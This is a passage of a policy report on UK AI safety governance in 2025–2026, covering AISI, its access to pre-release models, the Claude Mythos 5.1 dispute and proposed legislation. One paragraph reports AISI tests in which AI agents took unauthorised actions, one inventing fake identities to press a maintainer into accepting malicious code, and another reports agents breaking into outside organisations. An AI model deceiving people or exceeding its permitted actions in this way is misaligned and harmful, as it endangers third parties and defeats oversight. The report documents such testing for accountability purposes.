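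## What became of the promises, 2025 to 2026

On 14 February 2025, five weeks after the reply, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would become the AI Security Institute. The renaming gave it no new status. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to Onwurah ten days later that the new name better reflected AISI's work on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other DSIT programmes. He had also set up a team in AISI to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

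AISI's work changed less than its name. It had covered cyber attacks and biological weapons from the start, and Kyle still wanted ministers to consider that danger might come "from the models themselves". His instruction about open and closed models did little to settle the question of access, because he could instruct AISI but not the developers. He did not mention the consultation or the statutory footing in the letter.

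### The missing consultation

The government had not opened a consultation by the end of spring 2025, the date given in CP 1242. A year later MPs and peers were still asking about it. On 20 May 2026 the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked in the Commons, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?", according to Westminster Brief. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied that the government had a very clear strategy and had delivered 75% of the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The government had promised the consultation in its response to that plan.

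The Lords debated the case for an AI bill on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, asked when the government would launch its consultation on AI regulation, almost 17 months after DSIT had promised one "shortly". Lord Watson of Invergowrie, also Labour, asked why ministers had dropped binding rules on the most powerful models for "a weaker approach through targeted regulation at the point of use". Another peer pointed out that the King's Speech had not mentioned an AI bill. So the government had not launched the consultation by June 2026, and Narayan did not mention it when he set out the government's AI policy to Parliament in October.

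Ministers had stopped repeating the promise but had not formally withdrawn it. In a written answer of 28 April on Parallel Parliament, Narayan favoured regulation at the point of use for "the vast majority of AI systems". In January 2025 that had been the policy for everything except the most powerful models, which were to have their own binding requirements. "Vast majority" leaves room for that exception, but Narayan did not say what had become of the binding requirements.

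In the Lords debate, the explanations for the delay came from people who wanted a law. Lord Holmes of Richmond, the Conservative who had secured the debate, said the government's defence was that it was too soon to legislate and that rules would stifle progress. Alexander thought her own side feared impeding growth and saw Europe as a warning. Both accounts fit the wording of CP 1242, in which the government had already moved growth ahead of safety.

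The government had made no further progress on giving AISI a statutory footing. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, said in the same debate that it was still a unit within DSIT. He had proposed a private member's bill to make it an independent statutory body with a role in testing before and after deployment, but the bill was unsuccessful in the ballot that decides which private members' bills get parliamentary time.

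### Access up to the summer of 2026

Voluntary access went better than the other two promises for about eighteen months. Narayan wrote in his April 2026 answer that AISI had tested more than 30 models. The figure in November 2024 was 16. He did not say how many of the tests came before release, which was also missing from the earlier figure. He wrote that AISI's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment", which partly answers a question the committee had asked two years before, but he gave no example.

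Anthropic had been more specific in September 2025, when it said it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The researchers tried to get around early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic used their findings to change its defences. This is Anthropic's favourable account of its own conduct, but it gives the kind of detail that DSIT had declined to give the committee.

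MPs still could not find out which companies were cooperating with AISI. In January 2026 one MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan refused to give a "running commentary", citing security and commercial sensitivities, and said on Parallel Parliament that AISI aimed to publish results where it could.

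The high point came in the spring with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability and gave it to a small group of partners instead. Tarassenko told the Lords that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and Narayan told the Commons that AISI had engaged with Anthropic on it before deployment. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative opposed to new regulation, said in June that the episode proved AI companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first, but by September Anthropic had left AISI out.

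### A new government and the Mythos 5.1 dispute

In the meantime Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and his government had abolished DSIT, the department that made the promises in the reply. By 7 September Narayan was Minister for Artificial Intelligence, with posts in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A minister in a third department, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, was responsible for cyber policy. AISI survived, but ministers had rearranged the government around it without needing to ask Parliament about AISI, an insecurity that a statutory footing was meant to end.

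Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the *Financial Times* then reported that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI for testing before release, though similar American organisations had been able to test it. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. As in April 2024, the public learned of a refusal from the press rather than ministers.

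Anthropic had not replied to ITPro's questions when the article came out. The Cabinet Office did not deny the report. Its spokesperson said that AISI continued to collaborate closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release only the week before. The government had declined in January to say which models it had access to, but in September it volunteered the name of one when doing so helped its case.

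The model's sensitivity is a possible but weak explanation for the refusal. Mythos 5.1 lets vetted researchers do cybersecurity and biology work that Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model, blocks, and only selected American organisations could use it. But Ticong points out that AISI had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had also restricted that one to selected American organisations after a US government review.

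A few weeks before the launch, AISI had also reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run, an agent made up several identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, which a human rejected. AISI had enabled internet access and disabled the provider's cyber safeguards for the test, so the results do not predict how agents behave in ordinary use. Anthropic accepted that its security controls and the model's behaviour were both at fault. Neither ITPro nor Ticong reports that AISI suffered any consequences for publishing the findings, though the timing will make some readers suspect it.

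Another explanation appeared in October, when *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models. That would explain both Anthropic's refusal and its silence. It is harder to reconcile with the test of GPT-6 Astra, unless the block came later or covered only some models.

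Narayan's own account is compatible with American pressure. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the government had been working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks had run from a gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He said AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". Muncaster describes this as a resumption of testing, while Narayan spoke of retaining access. Either way, ministers had to negotiate for access that their predecessors had announced as agreed in 2023. Narayan named only a Google model, so his statement does not show whether Anthropic had started sharing again.

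### The measures of 12 October

Narayan made his statement amid public alarm about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. During testing, several had broken into outside organisations, including government bodies. Narayan told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. Emran Mian had told the committee something similar in 2023.

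He announced mostly defensive measures. He extended two pilot programmes that had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments. Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The government would explore how British hardware expertise could help verify developers' claims about their systems, and it would consider strengthening a cyber security bill already in the Lords. He did not offer to make AISI a statutory body or to require developers to provide models for testing.

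He gave two messages within a few weeks on the need for a law. He told Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese (2026) reported on 8 October in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the position, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban. Since developers train most frontier models abroad, a British ban on training would have little effect on the models people in Britain use.

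On 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no power to stop them from releasing it.

### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill Narayan chose had a different purpose. It expands existing rules on the cyber security of essential services, such as health, energy and drinking water, and of the digital companies that support them. A regulated organisation would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

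On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's aim as understanding how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, would follow, along with an industry consultation separate from the one DSIT had promised.

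Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article hostile to the clause, reads it much more broadly. She says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. A developer could count as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. The two descriptions are compatible, because a government that wants to investigate incidents may well need powers of inspection. The practical extent of the powers would depend heavily on the secondary legislation.

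Even on Smith's reading, the clause fits the committee's problem poorly. It reaches a developer through an essential service that relies on the developer's model, which suits an investigation after something has gone wrong. No hospital or power station depends on an unreleased model yet, although ministers might try to use their power over the company to ask about its next model. Mythos 5.1 would have been especially hard to reach because only American organisations could use it.

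Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, made a more direct proposal. In the amendment paper published by UK Parliament, he refers to a new section headed "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". Such powers would have taken AISI well beyond the advisory role that DSIT intended for it in January 2025.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December.

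### Waiting or compulsion

Ministers had some respectable reasons for holding back. A law on a fast-moving technology can be out of date before anyone enforces it. Lord Harper wanted only a short law requiring existing regulators to apply agreed principles. In the June debate, he warned against repeating the Online Safety Act and "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time". Young added that AI was one of the few growing parts of the economy, and that regulation favours established companies with compliance departments over newcomers. His point about newcomers counts against a general AI law, but it has little force against duties on a handful of established developers.

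Dependence on foreign developers is a more serious difficulty. Smith argues that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and needs quick access to American and Chinese models, partly to find weaknesses in its own software before attackers do. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, relative to the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes. The gap of four percentage points between the UK and the EU is a better guide to how many releases an AI law might delay or block, though it probably also includes the effect of other European rules.

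The argument that compulsion would spoil cooperation became somewhat weaker in September, because cooperation had failed without any compulsion. A voluntary system depends on companies' willingness to take part, and Watson had already warned that a "more blindly profit-driven company" might not hold back a dangerous model as Anthropic had. On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI safety law and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

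A law would not have solved everything. If Washington had forbidden Anthropic to share Mythos 5.1, a British Act could not have overridden the order. Britain could have threatened to keep the generally available Fable 5.1 off its market, but that would have hurt British users too. A right to see models would give ministers a reliable warning, but they would still need a power to act on it. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, reminded Narayan in May that AISI's testing had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images.

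### "Guardrails for growth"

By the autumn a different select committee had taken up the subject. This was the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which examines one of Narayan's new departments. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director dated 7 September, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for an answer, which offered a date when Parliament was not sitting.

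The meeting eventually took place in public on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. It also asked how the companies worked with AISI, which appeared last, with senior officials.

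The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689) on 18 November 2026. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including Byrne, were Labour, so a committee with a government majority was again criticising the government's policy. The committee found that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It praised AISI's work but wrote that "voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release", nor disclosure of incidents, nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

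The committee listed ten gaps and made recommendations on each. The second is the lack of statutory powers for model access. The 2024 report had not asked for such powers. The committee included this gap even though the government had tabled its new clause a month earlier. Other gaps include the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The committee also recognised that firms based in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", develop most of the leading models. It therefore wanted an international convention on AI safety as well as domestic legislation that included a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It asked for evidence on what Britain could do towards a convention during its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham had already promised to use the presidency to develop a "new global code" for AI. By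 custom, the government has until 18 January 2027 to reply to the committee.
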